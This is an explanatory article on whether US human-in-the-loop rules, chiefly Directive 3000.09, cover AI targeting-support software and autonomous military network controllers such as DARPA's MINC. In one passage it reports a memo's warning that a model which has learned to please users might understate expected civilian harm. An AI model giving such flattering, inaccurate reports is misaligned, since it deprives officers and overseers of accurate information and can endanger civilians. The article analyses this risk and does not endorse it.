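# Do human-in-the-loop rules for autonomous weapons cover AI that runs military command, targeting support and networks?

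## What the rules ask of a human, and which systems are in question

Human-in-the-loop rules require a person to approve a machine's proposed action before the machine carries it out. In military affairs, the phrase is used mostly in the debate on autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Governments commonly respond to worries about such weapons by promising that humans will decide when machines take life. But armed forces also use artificial intelligence (AI) in the staff work that comes before anyone fires, such as searching surveillance data for targets, comparing plans, and deciding whose messages go first over a crowded radio link.

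When an officer approves an air strike recommended on a screen, a human has decided, but software may have picked the building out of thousands, gathered the evidence against it, matched it with an aircraft and set the officer's deadline to respond. Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, does not apply to this software because it is not a weapon. Does any other rule cover such software, and how much does the officer still decide?

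The US Army tried out a chain of this kind in 2020 at a demonstration called Project Convergence. A ground station named TITAN compiled data from various sources. A program named Prometheus used that data to recognise threats and produce coordinates, and another system, FIRESTORM, paired the targets with weapons. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites the conclusion of Michael Meier, an Army adviser on the law of war, that none of the three is a weapon system, so the directive does not govern them.

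### In, on and out of the loop

The term "human in the loop" comes from control engineering. In 1965 M. J. Pedelty, reviewing artificial intelligence for NASA, sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Writers on weapons later used three categories. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves the specific action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, or off it, nobody approves the machine's actions or watches to stop them. Bode (2025) explains in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that a person in the loop considers particular targets before the attack or picks from a list, whereas a person on the loop may have only a time-limited veto.

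Under these definitions, whether a person is in the loop depends on which process is meant. DiNapoli, an Army lawyer who wants the department to drop the term, illustrates this with adaptive cruise control. The driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if it is keeping a distance from the car ahead, even though the driver does the same things in both cases. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft to fly beside crewed fighters, and in 2022 Frank Kendall, then its secretary, described the pilot as calling plays for them. It is similarly unclear whether that pilot is in the loop. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, counts a person who only gives the initial order as out of the loop.

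The labels also set no minimum for what the person does. DiNapoli remarks that the label is the same whether the person is awake or asleep at the switch. The Army's C-RAM gun detects and tracks incoming rockets and mortar rounds, a human operator certifies the target, and very soon afterwards the gun fires hundreds of rounds. A former operator described pressing a button to authorise fire, with barely enough time for a human to react. Some critics would call that operator out of the loop.

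Officials have used the phrase "human in the loop" to say different things. A 2021 Department of Defense press release stated that the rules of engagement for small uncrewed aircraft still required a human in the loop. In 2024 Craig Martell, then the department's chief digital and AI officer, said he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. DiNapoli notes that the phrase does not appear in the department's own policy, although the White House applied it to nuclear weapons in a 2024 framework.

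### Judgment and control

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of Directive 3000.09, calls for weapons designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This cannot mean that a person must approve every target, because the standard applies to autonomous weapon systems, and a weapon that needs approval for every target is not autonomous. A commander might therefore meet the standard by deciding in advance where, for how long and against what kind of object to use the weapon. How much judgment is appropriate remains open. The Arms Control Association, a group that follows weapons policy, observed that the 2023 revision again did not clarify the phrase.

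Meaningful human control requires more than a person's formal approval of a use of force. The person must also understand it and be able to direct or stop it. The term entered international debate through a paper that the campaign group Article 36 wrote for a 2014 meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. A person can be in the loop without having this kind of control. The paper gave the example of someone who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information.

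States have never agreed on a definition. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control's 2014 proposal is among the strictest of the four that DiNapoli compares. It requires full awareness of the target area, active thought with enough time to deliberate, and a means of calling off the attack quickly. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2015 that operators make informed and conscious decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and be properly trained on a tested weapon. This is the only one of the four proposals that does not require a person to be able to intervene. That omission matters for defensive guns and missiles, which may finish an engagement before anybody can react.

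DiNapoli opposes the requirement. He considers control generally meaningful if "a human maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes", and says a human can shape them during design and testing as well as during operation. The International Committee of the Red Cross is less sure that control during development and deployment can make up for its absence when the weapon picks its targets.

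The button-presser is in the loop without meaningful control, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a commander who knows a thoroughly tested weapon well releases it for one hour over a stretch of sea where only warships sail. Nobody is in the loop for the individual attack, but the commander has exercised a good deal of judgment and, on DiNapoli's definition, probably control too.

### The targeting cycle

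Approval is one step in a long process that US doctrine calls targeting, which means selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides targeting into six phases, and three kinds of AI can be used in them.

Command software proposes plans, such as which forces to send where. Targeting support software finds targets, nominates them (proposes attacking a particular object or person) and ranks them. Both are decision-support systems, which give people information or advice but don't fire weapons. A network controller, by contrast, selects the links, frequencies and routes that carry each user's data and sets the order of priority.

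An invented fuel depot will serve as the example.

1. *Objectives and guidance.* The commander sets priorities, the criteria for identifying targets, and who may validate them. Say the aim is to halt the enemy's tanks within a week. Command software could compare ways of doing so, but Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, judged such support for high-level aims to be more aspiration than practice.
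2. *Target development and prioritisation.* Analysts study the enemy's fuel supply as a system, find that it hangs on one depot, and a component of the force, such as its air command, nominates the depot. Targeting support does its main work here. Where the target is a person, the software may compare that person's daily habits with those of known suspects and flag a match.
3. *Capabilities analysis.* Staff weigh the available weapons, and other means, against the parts of the depot that matter most. Software of FIRESTORM's type pairs target with weapon. Other tools look for reasons to hold back: Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir application, used by the US Air Force, that can scan unstructured material for signs of civilians.
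4. *Commander's decision and force assignment.* Commanders settle which targets to attack and with which forces. Public promises about human decisions tend to picture this moment, or the release of the weapon itself. Command software may already have drafted the assignment.
5. *Mission planning and force execution.* A unit plans the attack in detail and carries it out. An autonomous weapon operates here, and targeting support can follow the target if it moves.
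6. *Combat assessment.* Staff judge what the attack achieved. If image-analysis software rates the depot as half intact, the depot may go back on the list.

Blanchard and Bruun condense the targeting cycle into four phases. They place decision support in all four but autonomous weapons only in mission execution, so a rule that covers only the weapon does not apply until that phase.

Network controllers manage the flow of information between the phases. Doctrine assumes that the people who plan a mission have direct access to detailed information about the target, and that units report in good time. Both depend on a working link. Suppose the link to an aircraft has little bandwidth and the controller sends orders before a drone's video. The pilot then has the order to bomb a depot, but not the video showing a bus at its gate. The controller has not classified the bus, and it need not have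 any information about the depot.

All this describes deliberate targeting, which produces planned targets. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up during current operations, usually within the running 24-hour period, and it shortens the work to six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The functions of the software stay the same, but people have far less time to question them. (The joint manual has probably changed since 2018. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) lists updates from it, among them 50 revised definitions, in the service's own targeting manual of May 2026.)

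### How software shapes a strike without firing

Software affects a strike by determining what people see. If a program ranks two hundred buildings, a few appear on the first screen, and a tired analyst may never scroll to the rest. Blanchard and Bruun observe that a system that prioritises targets influences which ones its user notices and focuses on. An officer who can reject anything on the screen still has no reason to ask about something that never reached it. The effect is much the same whether a filter removed a video feed or a network controller held it back.

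Bode distinguishes between decision support that collects and presents data, support that predicts, and support that advises on a preferred course of action. Advice narrows the options an officer considers, and it can do so even when everything in it is true. If the software offers three ways to bomb a depot but leaves out the option of blocking the road that leads out of it, the officer will probably choose one of the three.

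These systems can also reduce the time a person has to decide. Militaries want faster recommendations so they can make faster decisions, but Blanchard and Bruun point out that speed also allows more attacks in quick succession, before anyone obtains better information. Even without a deadline, an officer who receives sixty nominations an hour from targeting software has an average of one minute for each, whatever the regulations require. A network controller can have a similar effect, since a warning that arrives four minutes late leaves its reader four minutes less to respond.

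A comparison in Blanchard and Bruun's report shows why these influences matter so much. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something prevents it, whereas a decision-support system that makes the same mistake does no harm until a person believes it and acts on it. Preventing that harm depends on the person's chance to challenge the output, which filtered information, a short list of options and a full queue all reduce. At worst, according to the report, the operator passively approves whatever comes up, and the decision-support system in effect works as an autonomous weapon.

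Automation bias makes this worse. People with this bias trust a machine's output more than their own critical thinking and accept it without enough checking. Bode notes that the pressure and stress of war strengthen this tendency.

### Whether a final human decision is enough

US commanders say humans remain in control when AI supports targeting. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* quotes one who distinguishes between AI "supporting the kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, and AI "controlling" it. Defence Industry Europe reported the same position from Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, who said AI shortens work that used to take hours or days while humans keep the authority to order a strike. A decent argument for this position is that a person who no longer has to read every intercept has more attention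 left for deciding whether to attack, and can still refuse.

Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that the final human decision may have little substance, because software that helps identify, select and nominate targets can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions that carry legal weight. Bode likewise warns that a person placed at the end of the process may provide only the appearance of control. Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) rejects the claim that humans have dropped out of targeting but holds that AI has changed how their judgment works.

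One version of the sceptical argument goes too far in claiming that human control is an illusion because machines handle more data than any person could check. DiNapoli answers that a conductor need not play every instrument to direct an orchestra. That seems right, but a conductor can hear the orchestra, and an officer who sees the depot only through the software may have no comparable way to notice an error. The dispute is about what the person needs before giving an approval. For the commanders, it is enough that the person has the authority to refuse. Their critics want the person to have time and independent evidence as well, since without them it is hard to know when to refuse.

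## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and what its text covers

US officials often cite Directive 3000.09 when they promise that humans will keep control of AI in war. The Department of Defense issued the directive in November 2012 and replaced it with a new version in January 2023. Because it is internal policy, the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. President Trump ordered an update by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but the 2023 version still appears to be the latest one published.

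Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, told reporters at its release that it was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The revised directive grew from 15 pages to 24. A follow-up article in Breaking Defense listed a flowchart, a working group and several paragraphs of ethical principles among the additions, and found no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Some smaller wording changes are more relevant to software.

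### What the directive applies to

The directive covers the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. It also covers the force they apply, including non-lethal force and non-physical force such as jamming. Four of its seven exclusions are kinds of munition: unguided munitions, munitions that an operator manually steers to the target, mines, and unexploded ordnance.

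The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous "cyberspace capabilities". The 2012 version excluded cyberspace systems "for cyberspace operations". Because the new wording drops that purpose, a lawyer could read the exclusion as covering more software, perhaps including software that runs a military network. The glossary has no definition that would settle the question.

The directive also does not apply to unarmed platforms, with or without a crew. It would not cover a surveillance drone, for example, even if the drone used AI to find targets for an armed aircraft.

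The last exclusion, added in 2023, is for autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". It probably changed little in practice, because the 2012 version also applied only to weapon systems. But it shows that the drafters thought of autonomous systems that aren't weapons and deliberately left them out.

### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense defines autonomous weapon systems to include weapons that an operator watches and can stop, as long as they can choose and attack targets by themselves once switched on. The directive calls these operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems. The wording of the definition changed from "human operator" in 2012 to "operator" in 2023. This has no practical effect because the glossary defines an operator as a person, so another AI program cannot fill the role.

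A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Homing missiles qualify if their crews launch them so that they will probably find only the chosen targets. A specific target group could be, for example, a particular formation of tanks. A model of tank is too general, so a munition that attacks any tank of that model would be autonomous.

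Moving targets make this boundary hard to apply. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a drone swarm that a brigade sends against a tank formation. The tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then search for individual tanks, the definition doesn't settle whether the operator selected those tanks.

The directive defines autonomous weapons by what they can do, but semi-autonomous weapons by what the department intends them to do. The Altius, made by the US company Anduril, is a loitering munition, a drone that searches an area for a target and then dives into it. According to Just Security, the Altius can recognise and track targets by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each attack. It could plausibly fit both definitions. Such a weapon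 avoids the directive's most demanding review as long as the department intends no autonomous mode for it. Commanders would then need new approval to use it autonomously, but that restriction may exist only in policy and training.

### Human judgment without a human in the loop

The requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment is primarily about design. Engineers must build the weapon so that commanders and operators can exercise that judgment. The weapon must also finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or request further operator input. Its controls must be easy for a trained operator to understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. People who authorise or operate the weapon must use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders on when it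 may fire.

The directive's standard of "appropriate" human judgment is deliberately flexible. According to a 2018 government paper quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. The primer takes the standard to mean that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it by hand.

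The directive gives commanders little guidance on when they may release an autonomous weapon. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) calls this a gap. He says the directive details how to get a weapon developed, tested and approved, but not what a commander must do before using it.

The directive also does not require a human in the loop. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls the supposed requirement a myth and explains that the drafters left the phrase out on purpose. His main example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly, but can switch it to an automatic mode when too many missiles or aircraft approach at once. The commander who authorised the gun's use and the operator who switched the mode have both exercised judgment, although nobody approves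 each burst of fire. Horowitz applies the same reasoning to a future air-to-air missile that looks for its own target after launch and cannot be recalled.

Officials still describe the directive as a human-in-the-loop rule. One told NOTUS in 2026 that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) agrees with Horowitz that human judgment over the use of force does not mean that a system operates with a human in the loop.

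Whether the official is right depends on what "in the loop" means. Deveraux thinks a human is always in the loop, because people design the weapon, give it a mission and choose where to release it. By that definition, the official's assurance would hold for practically any weapon, including the missile that nobody can call back. If "in the loop" means that a person approves the specific attack, the statement is wrong about the directive. It could still be true of a given operation, since rules of engagement can require that approval even though the directive doesn't.

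Horowitz attributes the confusion partly to senior leaders whose statements depart from official policy, and partly to people mixing up the operator's decision about one target with the commander's decision to use force at all. He wants the armed forces to adopt autonomous weapons faster and thinks the myth discourages them, so he has an interest in the argument, but his claim about the text is correct and anyone can check it. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because a separate policy commits to keeping a human in the loop for them.

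### The senior review

The directive's strongest safeguard is a senior review for some autonomous weapons, on top of the testing and legal checks that other weapons go through. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development. It needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group drawn from across the department advises these officials.

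At the first review, the three officials check that the design allows appropriate human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review. At the second review, they look for evidence that the weapon, its controls and the operators' training work under realistic conditions, against an enemy trying to defeat them. Research, prototypes and early experiments come before the first review, and Horowitz stresses that the directive doesn't limit them.

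The Department of Defense exempts four groups of weapons from the senior review, though not from ordinary testing:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect occupied bases or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, provided that they select only materiel (equipment and other objects) as targets;
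- operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against materiel;
- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-physical force to materiel.

The 2023 version added the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and a provision for networked defence, which allows the weapon to be some distance from the base or ship it protects. It also removed a 2012 requirement that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms be designed not to pick new targets if the aircraft or vehicle lost its link to the operator. A weapon built to pick new targets after losing the link would now presumably count as autonomous and need the review.

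The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The 2012 waiver could not cover the legal review, but the 2023 waiver clause drops that limit. The change may matter less than it seems, because another part of the directive requires the armed services to review the legality of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon they acquire, and the waiver does not apply to that part.

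Very little is public about how the department has used the review. In March 2019, a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a senior official as saying in August 2023 that the process under the updated directive had started and that its details were classified. The department repeatedly declined to tell the outlet whether any particular weapon had gone through the review, so the public can't tell whether it has ever stopped or changed a weapon.

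In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, as reproduced in the legislation archive AGORA, Congress also required annual reports through 2029 listing each lethal autonomous weapon that senior officials have approved or exempted by waiver, with dates. The following year's act, summarised in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, requires the department to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver and explain it. A program that only nominates targets would not appear on these lists unless the department classed it as a weapon.

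### Whether the text reaches targeting software

One argument for including such programs is based on the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. The Department of Defense lists functions that such a weapon may automate, including identifying potential targets, cuing them to operators (drawing operators' attention to them) and prioritising targets that have already been selected. Targeting support software does much the same. If the directive covers these functions when a missile's own computer performs them, it seems odd for it not to cover them when a computer at headquarters does.

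But the list describes "weapon systems that employ autonomy" for these purposes. It sets out what a weapon may do and still count as semi-autonomous, and doesn't make everything that cues targets a weapon. Coverage therefore depends on what counts as a weapon system, and for that the directive only refers to the department's military dictionary, which has traditionally included related equipment in its definition. By that definition, a gun's fire-control computer, which aims it and times its shots, would seem to be part of the gun. It is much harder to say the same of a program that proposes targets to a whole headquarters, whose staff may then send an aircraft, a rocket battery or nobody.

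A change in the glossary also somewhat strengthens the case for coverage. In 2012 the Department of Defense defined target selection as the "determination" that a force is to engage a target. The 2023 definition is the "identification" of a target for engagement, which is closer to what a nomination program does when it picks one building out of thousands. The new wording allows a strained argument that a missile fired at that building is autonomous because a machine selected its target. The argument is strained because the directive lets software identify potential targets as long as an operator decides which ones to engage. Even if the argument succeeded, the senior review would cover the missile but not the program.

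*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues more broadly that the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on the human's role in targeting, not on what the system is made of. Software that assigns targets and determines when to strike them should therefore count. This is a good reason to revise the directive, as CSIS proposes, but it describes present practice less well, since CSIS itself observes that people still apply the category to the drone or munition that delivers the force. Even the proposed definition would cover only software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, so it would exclude a program that gives an officer a ranked list of targets.

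In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. In their view, policymakers have neglected such software because they assume that it preserves human judgment as long as a person gives the final order. Rosen and Anderson-Samways reject this assumption, as Dorsey and Bo do, and add that the newest models can fail in ways an officer may not notice. For instance, a model that has learned to please its users might understate expected civilian harm when an accurate figure would complicate the mission. Researchers have observed this type of failure in experiments, but the memo presents it only as a plausible risk in operations.

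The memo's reading fits the directive's text better. It agrees with Meier's conclusion about the Army's Project Convergence software, and the 2023 exclusion supports it. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senators Coons and Reed, likewise lists "artificial intelligence capabilities" separately from autonomous weapon systems. Coverage is uncertain where software and weapon are closely joined. Suppose the nomination program also sends coordinates to a launcher, and an officer has ten seconds to cancel before it fires. Together, the program and launcher can select and engage a target without further intervention, so they look very much like an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. An AI agent that plans an operation and carries out some of the steps itself would be harder to classify, and Just Security considers its status under the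 present definitions unclear.

### The text applied to four systems

The table assumes that the US armed forces operate each system and that no waiver applies.

| System | Does the directive apply? | Does it need senior review? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition | Yes | Not if an operator selects each target or specific group; yes if the munition is meant to select its own | An added autonomous mode, or orders to attack a whole class of target |
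| Air-defence battery in automatic mode | Yes, as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon | No, while it protects an occupied base from incoming missiles and other materiel | Use for attack, selection of people as targets, or loss of the operator's ability to stop it |
| Stand-alone target-nomination program | Probably not | No | Making it part of a weapon's fire control, or letting it order an attack |
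| Network controller | No | No | Adding a function that applies force, such as jamming an enemy's radar |

Loitering munitions can be semi-autonomous or autonomous under the directive. Just Security describes earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 as largely piloted by an operator until the final dive. They could keep chasing a chosen target after losing their data link, and would be semi-autonomous. The Israeli Harpy, which has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s, was arguably autonomous. To field a new weapon like the Harpy for attack, the department would need both senior approvals.

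The air-defence battery is the clearest case of an autonomous weapon, yet it needs no senior review. Horowitz defends the exemption for defensive systems on the grounds that they have existed for decades and that existing reviews are enough to keep them safe. The exemption is based on the weapon's purpose and does not address how well its crew understand what the automatic mode is doing at a given moment. Other provisions address that through testing, training and the design of the controls.

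The result is harder to defend for the nomination program. A drone that picks out one radar by itself may need approval from three senior officials before use, while a program that proposes hundreds of buildings as targets doesn't need their approval. Blanchard and Bruun's point that a nomination harms nobody until a person acts on it supports the distinction, but much less so if that person can't realistically check the nomination.

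A network controller is even further from the directive's scope, because it doesn't have to handle targets at all. It can still affect a weapon that the directive covers, by delaying data the weapon's operator relies on. The glossary lists "communications degradation" as a cause of weapon failure, so testers of an air-defence battery have reason to check how the battery responds when its data arrives late. But the directive doesn't require anyone to examine how the controller decided whose data to delay.

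### The rules that apply anyway

Software outside the directive is still subject to other rules. An officer who orders a strike must obey the law of war and the rules of engagement, whether a program or an analyst identified the target. The official who spoke to NOTUS relied on this point, saying that responsibility for the lawful use of AI lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

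The directive also reprints the Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI, which the department adopted in February 2020 and which cover its "AI capabilities" in general, not only weapons. They require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. So a standard very close to the one for autonomous weapons already applies to targeting software and network controllers, but they are not subject to the directive's senior review, in which officials confirm that a system meets the standard before it is fielded.

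The directive does not require any senior official to confirm that officers using a stand-alone target-nomination program can exercise real judgment over what it proposes. This matters because the people who order a strike are held responsible for it, usually after something has gone wrong. Suppose forty officers use a program that regularly misses signs of civilians at fuel depots. Each officer is responsible for their own decisions, but none may see enough cases to notice the pattern. A test before fielding could find the fault for all of them. Ordinary purchasing and testing rules may require such a test, and the directive's approvals were meant only to supplement those rules.

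## AI that controls military networks

Officers can see what a target-nomination program proposes, even when the program is faulty, but an AI network controller's work is much harder to see. If the controller drops a video feed, the officer who needed it may notice only that the other feeds are working normally.

### How network control works

Military units communicate over short-range radio, satellite links and private mobile networks. The capacity of each link varies as vehicles move, the weather changes or an enemy jams a frequency. Signals staff have traditionally chosen the network settings before an operation and changed them by hand. The Pentagon's advanced research agency, DARPA (2021), described military networks as manually configured, prone to error and difficult to scale.

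A network controller automates this work in a constantly repeating cycle. Suppose a drone is sending video of the fuel depot to a headquarters eighty kilometres away. The controller measures how much data each link can carry, how long the data takes to arrive and how much of it gets lost. It then predicts changes, for example that the drone will need more capacity when it starts a close pass over the depot, and that its signal will fade when it flies behind a ridge. The controller assigns frequencies so that nearby radios don't interfere with each other, and it picks a route, perhaps through a second drone and then a satellite. If the route can't carry everything, the controller ranks the traffic, then delays, compresses or drops whatever ranks lowest.

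A jammer adds noise to a frequency, so radios on that frequency have to slow down or resend data. An AI controller can move them to another frequency, find another route or cut traffic, but it has to act quickly or the connection fails. If a controller changed its routes twice a second, it would make 7,200 changes an hour. Even if only one in a hundred needed a person's approval, an operator would receive 72 requests an hour, many of them about conditions that had already changed. So people can set the goals and limits, watch the results and intervene, but they can't approve each change.

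A controller doesn't need machine learning to do this, since fixed rules can handle much of it. DARPA calls its own software autonomous without specifying a technique. It makes little difference to an officer waiting for a video feed whether a trained model or a fixed rule dropped it.

### Mission-Integrated Network Control

DARPA announced the Mission-Integrated Network Control (MINC) programme in 2021, seeking software that "autonomously prioritizes information and communications paths" across many military networks at once. Choosing paths is ordinary network engineering, but to prioritise information the software also needs some measure of how much each piece matters to the operation.

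DARPA's programme page, *Mission-Integrated Network Control* (MINC), divides the work into three parts. One is a secure layer of control software on top of the existing networks. It builds on software-defined networking, in which a control program, rather than each network device, sets where data is sent. Companies mostly use this technique on networks of similar equipment, whereas MINC has to control a mixture of old and new military systems.

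Another part manages the network's settings together with the information that flows through it. When capacity is short, the controller can therefore look for more or send less information. *Mission Integration Network Control* (2021), a post on the blog Acquisition Talk, quotes DARPA's solicitation as saying that "suboptimality may be tolerable" if the right mission-critical information arrives at the right time. By that standard, a network that carries less data than it could may still succeed.

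The remaining part determines which information flows are critical. In DARPA's *MINC Program Aims to Enable Critical Data Flow Even in Contested Environments* (2022), programme manager Mary Schurgot says the research teams will "translate mission objectives into network management policies". For instance, a commander's order to halt the enemy's tanks within a week might become a rule that drone video of fuel depots takes priority over supply reports, and the commander might never see that rule.

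DARPA expects the software to adapt to feedback from operators and to spare them much of the manual configuration. In its announcements, DARPA doesn't specify whether an operator could veto a change before it takes effect. An operator who watches the network and corrects it afterwards would be on the loop rather than in the loop.

Targeting is one of the purposes for which DARPA designed MINC. DARPA wants the programme to support "kill webs", which link many sensors and weapons so that any sensor that finds a target can pass it to the weapon best placed to attack. The programme page also mentions "effects chains", a broader term for the steps that lead to a military effect. The same network could also carry medical requests and fuel orders.

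All of this is research. In 2022 DARPA selected teams led by CACI, BAE Systems and Peraton Labs. BAE's $24 million contract was for software to "anticipate, configure, and control" network resources, according to Defense Advancement's *Autonomous Network Technology for Multi-Domain Military Missions* (2022). DARPA planned a laboratory demonstration, then a trial with live and simulated forces, and finally work with the organisations that might adopt the software. Peraton's work was expected to end in June 2025, according to Shephard Media's *DARPA orders support for JADC2 enabling programme*. The programme page does not list any unit that uses the result.

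An Air Force research programme called Networking the Fight addresses a similar gap. It concerns the gateways that pass data between networks at different classification levels. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Network security, secure information, and trusted computing are aims of Air Force* reports that these gateways typically can't re-route mission data during a mission.

### A constructed example of four feeds on one link

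In this invented example, which is much simpler than a real network, a headquarters is deciding whether to strike a fuel depot. Its link carries 10 megabits per second (Mbit/s). Someone has given each of four feeds a value, and the controller sends the set of feeds with the highest total value that the link can carry.

| Feed | Capacity needed (Mbit/s) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Close video of the target | 6 | 9 |
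| Wide view showing civilians nearby | 5 | 6 |
| Positions of friendly forces | 1 | 5 |
| Map updates | 3 | 4 |

The close video and the wide view need 11 Mbit/s together, so the link can't carry both. Friendly positions and map updates fit alongside either one. The total value is 9 + 5 + 4 = 18 with the close video, compared with 6 + 5 + 4 = 15 with the wide view. The controller therefore sends the close video, the friendly positions and the map updates, and drops the wide view.

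The choice changes only if the wide view's value exceeds the close video's value of 9. Raising it from 6 to 8 would reflect greater concern for civilians but would not change what the officer sees.

The officer approving the strike may never learn that the controller dropped the wide-view feed. The close video is sharp, friendly forces are well away from the depot and the map is current, so the officer has little reason to ask for the wide view unless the display marks it as missing. The officer still has full authority to refuse the strike, but can't see the bus that would be a reason to do so.

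The bus disappeared from view because of the values a person had chosen. A signals officer might have set them weeks earlier, while thinking about video in general. If software derived the values from a commander's objective, as MINC's researchers hoped, people would be less directly involved even in that choice.

Setting the values also gives less control than it seems to. With the same four values, the controller makes quite different choices as the link's capacity changes:

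| Link capacity (Mbit/s) | Feeds sent | Total value | Wide view sent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | All four | 24 | Yes |
| 12 | Close video, wide view, friendly positions | 20 | Yes |
| 10 | Close video, friendly positions, map updates | 18 | No |
| 9 | Wide view, friendly positions, map updates | 15 | Yes |
| 8 | Close video, friendly positions | 14 | No |

As jamming reduces the link from 12 to 8 Mbit/s, the wide view disappears, comes back and disappears again. Each choice is correct given the values, but a person who set them on a quiet day would probably not have predicted this sequence. Someone who tested the controller only at 12 Mbit/s would have concluded that it always shows the civilians.

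Adding up separate values also leaves out how the feeds depend on each other. An officer deciding on a strike may find the close video very useful with the wide view and dangerously misleading without it. The controller in the example gives the close video 9 points either way. A better formula could account for this, but only if its designers knew which feeds an officer needs to see together.

Compression could ease the competition for capacity. *DARPA & Defense*, from the grant-advice website Granted, describes an August 2026 request for software to shrink video from small drones by 90 to 99 percent while preserving what an operator needs. With a 90 percent reduction, the two video feeds in the example would need 1.1 Mbit/s instead of 11, and all four feeds would fit easily. But the software would choose which parts of each picture the operator needs, so it could still leave out the bus.

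### Project Spectrum Strike

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US armed forces, opened a competition called Project Spectrum Strike in June 2026 to speed up approvals for using radio frequencies. Before a military unit uses a radio, a drone or a jammer, it needs permission to transmit on particular frequencies, partly because the signals could disrupt aircraft or satellite navigation. According to DIU's *Project Spectrum Strike*, approval can take 75 to 180 days, and DIU wants to cut that to fewer than five.

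Spectrum Strike therefore works much more slowly than a controller that changes routes during a battle. It determines in advance which frequencies a unit may use, and a controller can choose only among those. AI agents would read the application forms, apply the rules of several government agencies, model interference and route each request. They would approve low-risk requests automatically and flag high-risk ones for human review.

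DIU asks for software that works "without persistent human-in-the-loop bottlenecking" but still provides "human-on-the-loop functionality". This government office describes a human in the loop as a delay to remove, while governments in the debate on weapons offer one as a safeguard. The request may be reasonable, because a person who copies the same details between three databases adds little judgment, and a unit that waits five months for a frequency may have to operate without a working radio.

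DIU also keeps some substantial safeguards. The software must never miss interference that critically endangers flight safety or satellite navigation, and its workflows must be auditable. Evaluators will assess how well it identifies requests that human regulators would be likely to approve, so human judgment remains the standard even where no human reviews the request.

These safeguards depend on the software sorting requests correctly, because a person won't look closely at a dangerous request marked as routine. They also mainly address interference. A frequency that a brigade needs for its drone video may count as low-risk because it won't disturb civilian aircraft, even though losing it could affect a strike.

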